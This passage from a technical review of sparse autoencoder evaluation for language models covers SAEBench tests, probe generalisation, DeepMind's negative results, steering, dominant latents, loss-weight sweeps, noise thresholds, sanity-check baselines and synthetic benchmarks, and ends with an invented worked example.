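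Targeted probe perturbation extends this to several classes. For example, setting the latents for sports news to zero should lower the accuracy of a sports classifier but not a business classifier. Scores on this test are highest at an L0 above 400, where latents tend to be harder to describe, so optimising for it alone could make a dictionary less interpretable.

Both tests set latents to zero because a test that does this is harder to pass than one that uses steering. Strengthening one latent can change a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many others, but setting a few latents to zero removes the concept only if no other latents represent it.

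RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one attribute of an entity without changing its others. For example, it copies some latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended attribute and success at preserving the others. The latents to copy are selected by training on 7,000 labelled examples, so a high score shows that a suitable group of latents exists, but not that someone could find it without labels.

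The other two tests measure absorption and unlearning. The unlearning test suppresses latents for dangerous biological knowledge and checks whether this leaves other knowledge intact. It used only one of the available question sets because Gemma-2-2B scored too low on the others.

### Better reconstruction, mixed results elsewhere

Karvonen and colleagues ran these tests on over 200 autoencoders of seven types and found that a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity did not reliably improve the other scores. With 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and Matryoshka. But Matryoshka did best on five of the eight tests (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation) at an L0 of roughly 40 to 200. L1 autoencoders had the worst fidelity, but at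 an L0 above 200 they did best at detecting concepts with a single latent.

Increasing dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents also generally improved fidelity and automated interpretability, but it worsened absorption for every SAE type, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Someone who looked only at fidelity and latent descriptions would therefore choose the largest dictionary and might not notice that its general latents failed to activate in more of the cases they should cover.

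As in the tests by Gao and colleagues, no single L0 is best on every test. RAVEL scores, for example, are best at higher values than automated interpretability scores are. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, but advise comparing methods at several values between 20 and 200. Otherwise an apparent improvement may come from a difference in sparsity.

Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones, and researchers have tested many objectives only on GPT-2 or small Pythia models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage in removing spurious correlations on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M, perhaps because the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less clearly. Small differences in these scores can also be noise, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines.

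### Probing when the text changes

A good latent should still detect its concept when the language or style of the text changes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this as part of a larger comparison between probes trained on latents and ordinary probes trained on activation vectors. They collected 113 binary classification datasets and used public autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they chose the best of several methods on validation data and measured its AUROC on test data, both with and without latent probes among the methods.

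With plenty of balanced data, the validation step chose a latent probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The overall result was the same with few examples or few positive examples. In a direct comparison, latent probes beat ordinary ones on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the latent probes could use every token and the ordinary probes only the last one, but fell to 8.7% when both could use every token.

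Kantamneni and colleagues tested how well probes handle changes in the text by translating prompts, altering the spelling of names, or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Across eight such datasets, latent probes generally did worse than logistic regression on the activation vectors. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations, where it didn't activate on the phrase at all.

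The "living room" probe performed poorly on French text mainly because its most relevant latent was specific to English, rather than because it included irrelevant latents. When a language model ranked the probe's eight latents by relevance, keeping only the top one raised the AUROC on French text by just 0.024. The "Byzantine Empire" latent, by contrast, activates on three languages. A description such as "mentions of living rooms" would not have revealed this difference.

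Latents did help with one dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A latent that responded to bad grammar often disagreed with the labels, and in many of those cases the label was wrong. Three language models, by majority vote, judged 25% of the labels to be wrong. On those examples, the single latent was more accurate than either kind of trained probe, though logistic regression could also reveal that the labels had errors.

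Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight types of autoencoder published between October 2023 and December 2024, from L1 to Matryoshka. Newer types did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Deliberate changes to an input matter as well as natural ones. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that small deliberate changes can alter which latents activate while barely affecting the language model's own activations.

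### Google DeepMind's negative results

In their March 2025 report, Smith and colleagues studied one task of practical importance, detecting harmful user requests to a chatbot. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, some disguised in ways the probes had not seen. They expected latents to have an advantage because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental features of the training data.

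Instead, a linear probe on the activation vectors generalized better, with an AUROC above 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe on one autoencoder latent could not even fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents could, but it did noticeably worse on the new prompts than the probe on activations. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's complete reconstructions. The AUROC of these probes was lower than that of probes trained on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones. The autoencoder had discarded information that mattered mostly for new prompts, so the loss would barely have shown in a test on familiar prompts alone.

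The latents did reveal a fault in the data. One latent that separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this before the comparison, which helped the linear probe too. But they concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability, and gave research on improving them a lower priority.

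Marks objected that the experiment tests a different claim. Even if an autoencoder divided activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a classifier limited to a few of them might not generalise better. Marks argued that a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents, for instance to exclude those that respond to an irrelevant cue. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote both the DeepMind report and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, replied that this was only one of several failures behind the decision, and that such a large gap suggested the autoencoders had missed the right concepts.

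This is a good objection to the probes on a few latents, but it doesn't explain the result for complete reconstructions, where the probe could use everything the autoencoder had kept. Another reply is that a model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the labels, and that researchers could test whether latents predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

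Later work suggests the dictionary is the weak point. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on synthetic data with some combinations of concepts missing, then tested them on those combinations. For example, training might pair concept 2 with concepts 1 and 3, but never pair 1 with 3. A classical algorithm that searches for a good code for each input recovered the concepts almost perfectly when it used the true dictionary, but not when it used the autoencoder's dictionary. A better encoder alone would therefore not fix the problem, and training has to find better dictionary directions.

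On real activations, the same algorithm with a learned dictionary beat TopK autoencoders on all eight probing datasets for Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-70M, it was the only unsupervised method to beat probes on the raw activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also argue that linear probes should often fail on new combinations of concepts. DeepMind's probe did not fail, so either harmful intent is an easy case or the new prompts lacked the kind of combination that causes failure. Like this later work, the follow-up post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* considers further research reasonable but distinguishes this from confidence in current autoencoders.

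### Do interpretable autoencoders steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, compared the two directly. They trained 90 autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each, covering three language models, five types and six levels of sparsity. Interpretability was the SAEBench score. For steering, they added a latent's decoder direction during generation, and a language model rated the result from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), obedience to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean

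3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and is zero if any rating is zero. A fluent answer that ignores the concept therefore scores nothing.

Kendall's rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The relationship was strongest in very sparse autoencoders:

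| L0 | Correlation among 15 autoencoders |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Only the value for an L0 of 50 is statistically significant. The average over the six L0 levels is 0.17, and its confidence interval includes zero. The interpretability score is therefore not a reliable way to choose the objective that steers best at a fixed L0, except perhaps when that L0 is low.

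Most latents steer badly, so Wang and colleagues also looked for a way to select good ones. They amplify one latent at a time and measure the change in −log p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. If p rises from 0.25 to 0.5, for example, the measure falls by ln 2, about 0.69. They rank latents by the size of the change in either direction, try several groups from the ranking, and keep the group that steers best. An earlier method, the output score, instead favours latents that make a related set of tokens more likely. The steering scores were:

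| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but this figure is the difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. Relative to the output score itself, the improvements in the table are 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average. Keeping whichever group steers best may also inflate the method's scores. Choosing the right latents still made more difference than most changes of autoencoder, although every average score is far below the maximum of 2.

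After selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective latents. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that an autoencoder's average interpretability doesn't predict how well its best latents steer. The interpretability score is an average over a sample of each autoencoder's latents, not the selected ones, so the selected latents might still be easier or harder to interpret than others.

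### The most dominant latents

Zhang and Wang argue that people can explain a model's behaviour in terms of a dictionary's latents only if the latents work as basic units of explanation. They call these atomic interpretable units and derive five requirements: each latent represents one concept, no two latents represent the same concept, the dictionary covers every concept, no latent is dead, and few latents are active at once.

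The usual measures give every latent equal weight, but an explanation depends most on the latents with the largest values. Zhang and Wang therefore measure dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation. If three latents have values of 6, 3 and 1 on a token, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. In the autoencoders they studied, which have thousands of latents, the ten that activate most often typically account for 7.8% of the total.

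Their test, DAME, samples latents from four levels of dominance. A language model gets a latent's description and three passages with low, medium and high activation, and has to order the passages by activation. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. DAME can detect errors that yes-or-no tests miss. With 80 synthetic latents, Zhang and Wang compared the correct description with one that swapped the causes of high and medium activation. DAME rated the correct description higher for all 80 latents, while yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22.

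Across more than 600 autoencoders, the ranking was correct 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The average difference is small, but it reached 5.9 percentage points for BatchTopK, 5.1 for TopK and 4.0 for Matryoshka. Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders showed no significant difference, possibly because they had a high L0.

Zhang and Wang interpret the difference as hidden polysemanticity, meaning that dominant latents mix several concepts even when ordinary scores are good. A low ranking score could also mean that the description is poor, or that a single concept's strength is hard to judge from text. Their test on 210 autoencoders trained on synthetic data with known concepts is better evidence because it needs no descriptions. In that test, the dominant latents were less likely to activate within a single concept.

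Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the typical autoencoder, latents in the most dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average active latent.

Some of these pairs divide one function between different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one latent activates on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The cosine similarity is 0.74 between their decoder directions but only 0.21 between their encoder directions. The first latent was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, and both were active on only 7. Adding either decoder direction to the model's activations on a set of test prompts made the word "aim" more likely by a similar amount. An explanation that named only one of the latents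 would wrongly tie this effect to "the" alone or to possessives alone.

Reconstruction error, L0 and the share of dead latents can all look normal when this happens. Zhang and Wang's comparison includes neither C²R nor OrtSAE, so it is unknown whether the penalties in those two methods reduce sharding among dominant latents. For any objective, checking interpretability and overlap separately for the dominant latents is worthwhile, since an average over the whole dictionary can hide problems with them.

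### Matching tests to training aims

The second column of this table lists tests that depend as little as possible on the training loss, and the third lists tests for likely side effects.

| Training aim | Test that bears on it | Test that would expose side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Few active latents | Automated interpretability, weighted by how often latents are active | Increase in the language model's loss; DAME on dominant latents |
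| General latents without gaps | Absorption rate; sensitivity on newly written texts | Increase in the language model's loss at the same L0 |
| Separate latents for separate concepts | Spurious correlation removal; targeted probe perturbation; RAVEL | Sparse probing for distinct but closely related concepts |
| Latents that recur across seeds | Overlap of dictionaries and codes between new, separate runs | Number of live latents; sparse probing for rare concepts; absorption rate |
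| Latents that follow meaning across wordings | Probing on another language or style of text | Probing for names, numbers and grammar |
| Preserved model output | Accuracy on a specific behaviour, with reconstructions in place | Automated interpretability; spurious correlation removal; activations at later layers |
| Latents that steer well | Steering score on new instructions | Fluency; RAVEL's check that other attributes stay the same |

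## Setting the weight of an added term and running fair controls

The wrong weight can make a good term look useless. C²R, for example, barely reduced absorption at a weight of 0.1 and harmed the language model's output at 10. A sweep over weights also needs controls, because even at the best weight, a gain may come from something other than the term, such as a smaller effective dictionary or more varied training text.

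### A procedure for adding one term

1. Fix everything except the weight: the type of autoencoder, L0, dictionary size, texts and their order, number of tokens and learning rate.
2. Write down the rule for choosing the weight before training. One possible rule is to take the weight with the best target score, provided that explained variance stays within 0.02 of the baseline and at least 90% of the baseline's live latents survive.
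3. Train one run at zero and one at each of several weights that differ by factors of ten. Extend the range until the lowest weight changes nothing and the highest clearly worsens reconstruction, then try values in between.
4. For every run, record L0, explained variance, the number of live latents and the target metric.
5. Train the chosen weight and the baseline again with at least three new seeds, and report those runs.

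The new seeds matter because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. If you try five weights and none has any effect, the best score will average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value.

Delisle and Tan's sweep, which added L1 to TopK, is a good example because L0 and reconstruction barely changed and so could not explain the large gain in agreement between seeds. Jedryszek and Crook tried five nonzero coefficients from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ for their penalty on the autoencoder's weights, but the one they studied in detail was the largest, so the best value could be higher.

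### Why a weight does not carry over

Activation vectors in one model or layer can be many times longer than in another, and the parts of a loss grow at different rates with that length. If every activation vector becomes s times longer, the squared reconstruction error grows by s². To keep the same balance, the weight of an added term has to change as follows:

| Added term | How the term grows | Weight needed |
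|---|---|---|
| Squared difference between two codes | s² | Unchanged |
| L1 penalty, C²R | s | s times larger |
| L0 penalty, overlap between decoder directions, KL divergence, contrastive loss on cosines | Not at all | s² times larger |

In the earlier one-dimensional example, an L1 weight of 0.4 shrank a feature of strength 1 to 0.8. The same weight shrinks a feature of strength 10 only to 9.8. A weight of 4 is needed to shrink that feature by a fifth, to 8.

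McDougall and colleagues, who trained Gemma Scope 2, normalize the activation vectors at each layer and site by dividing them all by one fixed number, so that their mean squared length is 1. After training, they rescale the autoencoder's parameters so that it works on ordinary activations. This removes most of the problem, but massive activations can still cause trouble. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction carries 99.9% of the variance, so after normalization all the other directions share the remaining 0.1%. An overlap penalty that is mild on another model could then be hundreds of times too strong for the part of the activations that people want to interpret.

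Differences in how papers write the loss matter too. Some code averages the squared error over the entries of the activation vector instead of adding them up, which makes the error 2,304 times smaller on Gemma-2-2B. Gemma Scope 2 holds L0 near a target with the penalty

λ × (2/target) × (L0 − target)²

which is 2 × target times as large as the version given earlier, λ(L0/target − 1)². With a target of 100, the same λ is therefore 200 times as strong. McDougall and colleagues intend the factor 2/target to make the penalty's slope match that of an ordinary L0 penalty when L0 is twice the target. As printed, the slope there is 4λ rather than λ, so it is worth checking the formula before copying λ from the paper.

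Setting the weight as a ratio is more portable. For the short KL phase, Gemma Scope 2 minimises

(E + αβ KL) / (1 + β)

where E is the reconstruction error and α is Karvonen's scaling factor, which makes α KL equal to E. The setting β is then the size of the KL part relative to the reconstruction part, whatever the units, and β = 1 gives Karvonen's version. Two losses of equal size can still have gradients of very different sizes, so a small sweep over β remains necessary.

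### Warm-up schedules

At the start of training, latents point in random directions and contribute little to the reconstruction. A full-strength sparsity penalty can switch many of them off before they have learned anything, so most recipes raise the penalty's weight gradually from zero. In *SynthSAEBench*, autoencoders trained with L1 had no problem with dead latents as long as the weight rose linearly at the start.

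Warm-ups are easier to compare in tokens than in steps. Gemma Scope 2 uses 50,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or about 205 million tokens. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, a June 2026 paper from Alibaba, uses 2,000 steps of 20,480 tokens, or about 41 million. With the longer schedule, the added term would be below full weight for 41% of a 500-million-token run, a common length in the experiments described so far.

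*SynthSAEBench* also uses a controller to make L1 and JumpReLU autoencoders reach the same L0, which a fair comparison requires. At every step the controller compares a running average of L0 with the target and multiplies the sparsity weight by 1 + Δ if L0 is too high, or by 1 − Δ if it is too low, where

Δ = 0.0003 × tanh(10 × |L0 − target| / target)

With a target L0 of 25 and a current L0 of 30, Δ is about 0.00029, so the weight would rise by about a third over 1,000 steps. Once L0 starts moving towards the target, the controller divides its adjustments by 100 to avoid overshooting.

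An agreement term probably also needs a warm-up, because early in training the easiest way to make two codes agree is to switch latents off. A warm-up matters less for an overlap penalty, because randomly initialized directions barely overlap. The baseline should use the same sparsity and learning-rate schedules as the runs with the added term. Otherwise, the schedules could explain any difference in results.

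### What large public releases use

The largest recent release, Gemma Scope 2, combines several of the terms above. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, all its autoencoders use JumpReLU, the L0 penalty with a target, a penalty on latents that are active too often, and a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption. Google DeepMind (2025) also highlights Matryoshka training as a way to detect more useful concepts. By setting the frequency penalty high, McDougall and colleagues eliminated every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens. They used the KL phase for only a few of the autoencoders.

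The Alibaba autoencoders for Qwen3 use a simpler method, JumpReLU with an L0 penalty and no measure against absorption. Their developers suspect that splitting and absorption explain why, on attention-layer outputs, dictionaries of 65,000 latents recovered the model's performance less reliably than those of 16,000. A smaller community release, *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, uses BatchTopK with five nested groups and largely untuned settings.

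| Release | Sparsity | Other terms | Target L0 | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | JumpReLU | Matryoshka, frequency penalty, KL phase for a few | 10 to 150 | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Alibaba, for Qwen3 | JumpReLU | None | 80 or 160 | 16,000 or 65,000 |
| *a bunch of matryoshka saes* | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Not stated | 32,000 |

None of these recipes penalizes overlapping decoder directions or encourages agreement between views or seeds. This is some evidence about which terms practitioners consider worth using at scale, but the recipes were not chosen independently. The Alibaba team chose JumpReLU because of the results from the first Gemma Scope, and the Gemma Scope teams include the people who developed JumpReLU. McDougall and colleagues don't report results without the Matryoshka loss, but their release includes several seeds for one combination of dictionary size and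 L0 at selected layers, so outsiders can measure how much results vary between runs.

### How large a difference has to be

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin ran each of six SAEBench tests five times on the same public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the test's random seed. The last column gives the smallest difference between scores from two single runs that is significant at the 5% level.

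| Test | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, standard version, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
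| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

By this standard, OrtSAE's lead over BatchTopK in spurious correlation removal on Gemma-2-2B (0.322 versus 0.308) is too small to count, but Matryoshka's lead (0.385 versus 0.308) is large enough.

For single scores, the threshold is about 3.9 standard deviations. Averaging over S seeds for each autoencoder lowers it to t × √(2/S) standard deviations, where t comes from Student's distribution with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. For three seeds this is 2.78 × 0.82, or about 2.3. (The paper prints 1.6, which would be right only if the standard deviation were known exactly.)

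Retraining an autoencoder adds further variation. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed only in the number of nested groups, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures separated the versions better than chance. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the others were the overall RAVEL score and the 113-dataset probing test with one or five latents. On nine measures, a different version scored best with each seed. This is roughly what noise would produce, since chance alone gives three different winners 37.5% of the time. An added term usually makes a change of about this size, so a single run with and without it is weak evidence of its effect.

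### Scores that don't track recovery

A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on synthetic activation vectors built from known features. He then correlated each test's score with the average cosine between the autoencoder's decoder directions and the true features, after one-to-one matching:

| Test | With few latents | With many latents |
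|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features | 0.70 (1 latent) | 0.49 (16 latents) |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 (10 latents) | −0.64 (500 latents) |
| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 (10 latents) | 0.60 (500 latents) |

The spurious correlation removal test scored a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones, even when it removed 10 latents. The correlation between its scores and recovery ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed the synthetic data. On Gemma-2-2B, when this test and targeted probe perturbation each removed 500 latents, scores on both fell during training, as if an untrained autoencoder were better. Chanin advises against using either test.

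That advice weakens one of the arguments for Matryoshka, since its lead looked most useful on spurious correlation removal. It doesn't affect the absorption results, because the audit covered only general measures of quality. Probing was the most reliable of these, but it doesn't distinguish well between high-scoring autoencoders. With 16 latents, almost every autoencoder detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while the average cosine with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so synthetic data can't show whether they are reliable.

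### Controls for dictionary size and altered text

If an added term kills latents, the fair control is a new dictionary with as many latents as remain live in the penalised run, trained without the term at the same L0 and on the same tokens. Smaller dictionaries tend to agree more across seeds and have more sensitive latents, so a term can improve both scores just by removing latents. The work on weight regularization lacks this control. The comparison also requires the same definition of a live latent in both runs. Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as live if the cosine between its encoder and decoder directions exceeds 0.1, whereas most papers use how often it activates.

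Agreement between views needs three runs with equal numbers of tokens:

| Run | Training text | Agreement term |
|---|---|---|
| A | Originals | No |
| B | Originals and altered versions | No |
| C | Originals and altered versions | Yes |

The difference between A and B is the effect of more varied text, so only the difference between B and C is evidence that the term helps. A fourth run could keep the term but pair each text with an unrelated one. If this helps as much as the correct pairs, the benefit comes from the term's general restraint on the latents rather than from the content the paired texts share.

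### Random models and random dictionaries

In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported good interpretability scores for randomly initialised models, which suggests another check. One can train autoencoders with and without the added term on both the real model and a randomly initialised copy. The copy still receives real text, so its activations reflect which tokens are present. An equal gain on both models would mean that the term picks up something about the text or the autoencoder rather than what the language model has learned. The copy's activations may have a different scale, so the term's weight needs adjusting for the copy as described above.

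One check requires no additional training. Chanin took a trained autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder directions among the latents, so that each latent was paired with the wrong direction. Chanin also made a version with random weights and set its threshold to match the trained autoencoder's L0.

| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
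| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents activate, so they can't show whether a penalty on decoder directions improved those directions. The score of 0.744 for random weights also shows that 0.5 is too low a baseline for probing, because among thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept.

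Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set a harder standard by fixing part of the autoencoder at random values and training the rest. They froze either the decoder or the encoder. In a third version, "soft-frozen", the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These are the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160 with three seeds:

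| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.797 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.723 ± 0.031 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.731 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

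The fully trained version scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, and the soft-frozen version scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders and that the usual metrics are not enough to show that latents are meaningful.

No single baseline comes close to the fully trained version on every test, so "match" is too strong. The soft-frozen version loses 13 points of accuracy in probing with five latents. Across all layers and models, the fully trained version was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on single-latent probing and RAVEL, and three seeds are too few to establish equality in the other 19. At layer 19, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on RAVEL, so the test could not reveal a difference there.

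The soft-frozen dictionary is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A latent could therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to its starting direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 reduces the possible learned component to 0.31, but the RAVEL score was still 0.681, which is harder to attribute to learning.

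A weaker form of the criticism of the metrics still holds. Much of a good score can be achieved without a learned dictionary, so the gap above a frozen baseline is more informative than the score itself. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data with the same settings, repeating them over seeds, and examining the gap on each metric separately. It also makes sense to train the frozen-decoder version with and without an added term. If the term improves that version just as much, the gain can't come from better decoder directions. Beating a control is uninformative if the control itself fails, as one frozen JumpReLU decoder on Llama-3-8B did when it explained none of the variance.

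### Synthetic data with known features

Only synthetic data can show directly whether a term helps an autoencoder recover the true features. *SynthSAEBench* builds activation vectors with 768 entries from 16,384 known features. About two thirds of these features form trees in which a child can be present only with its parent, so absorption can occur. The most common feature has a base rate of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and about 34 features are present at once. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because a language model presumably also has more features than any autoencoder has latents. Training takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 chip, so a sweep with five seeds is practical.

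In these tests, Matryoshka autoencoders recovered features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but recovered features poorly. When more features overlapped, its explained variance rose while its recovery fell, so matching pursuit was using accidental overlaps to lower the error. Even Matryoshka latents detected the true features with an average F1 score of at most about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on labels.

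Rankings on synthetic data depend heavily on the set-up. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three features. With realistic differences in frequency, TopK recovered 43% and the other methods 7% to 9%, although all of them explained about 71% of the variance. Recovery is unusually hard in this experiment because the features overlap about two and a half times as much as in *SynthSAEBench*, according to that benchmark's scaling rule. But Korznikov and colleagues also ran their autoencoders on *SynthSAEBench*, and Matryoshka came last, the opposite of the benchmark's own result. They used a different measure of recovery and kept the training settings from their smaller experiment.

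A new term needs testing on several versions of the data. If a term is meant to reduce absorption, removing the feature trees from the data should eliminate most of its benefit. If the benefit remains, it comes from something other than reduced absorption. For an agreement term, one could generate pairs of vectors that share some features and differ in others, then check whether the shared features become easier to recover and how recovery of the others changes.

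### An invented example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone adds a penalty on differences between the codes of a text and its paraphrase to a BatchTopK autoencoder with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80. The target metric is sensitivity on newly written passages. They write down the selection rule beforehand, which is to take the weight with the highest average sensitivity, provided that explained variance falls by no more than 0.03.

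| Weight | Sensitivity, three seeds | Average | Explained variance | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 16,100 |
| 0.01 | 0.62, 0.61, 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 16,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.66, 0.67, 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 15,700 |
| 1 | 0.71, 0.73, 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 4,100 |

The rule selects a weight of 1, and the gain of 0.10 is ten times the standard deviation between seeds. But three quarters of the latents have died, so the result needs a control for size. The penalised runs also used paraphrases, which the baseline did not. Both controls leave out the penalty:

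| Control | Sensitivity, three seeds | Average | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,100 latents, original texts | 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 16,384 latents, originals and paraphrases | 0.63, 0.62, 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

At a weight of 1, the penalty achieves no more than shrinking the dictionary would, since an ordinary dictionary with 4,100 latents does just as well. A weight of 0.1 looks better because it keeps almost all the latents and beats the control trained on the same paraphrases by 0.03. That is more than the 0.023 needed to tell them apart with three seeds and a standard deviation of 0.01. The penalty therefore seems to have a small effect of its own, less than a third of the apparent gain. Because 0.1 was chosen only after the first choice failed, the result needs to be tested on new seeds before anyone reports it.
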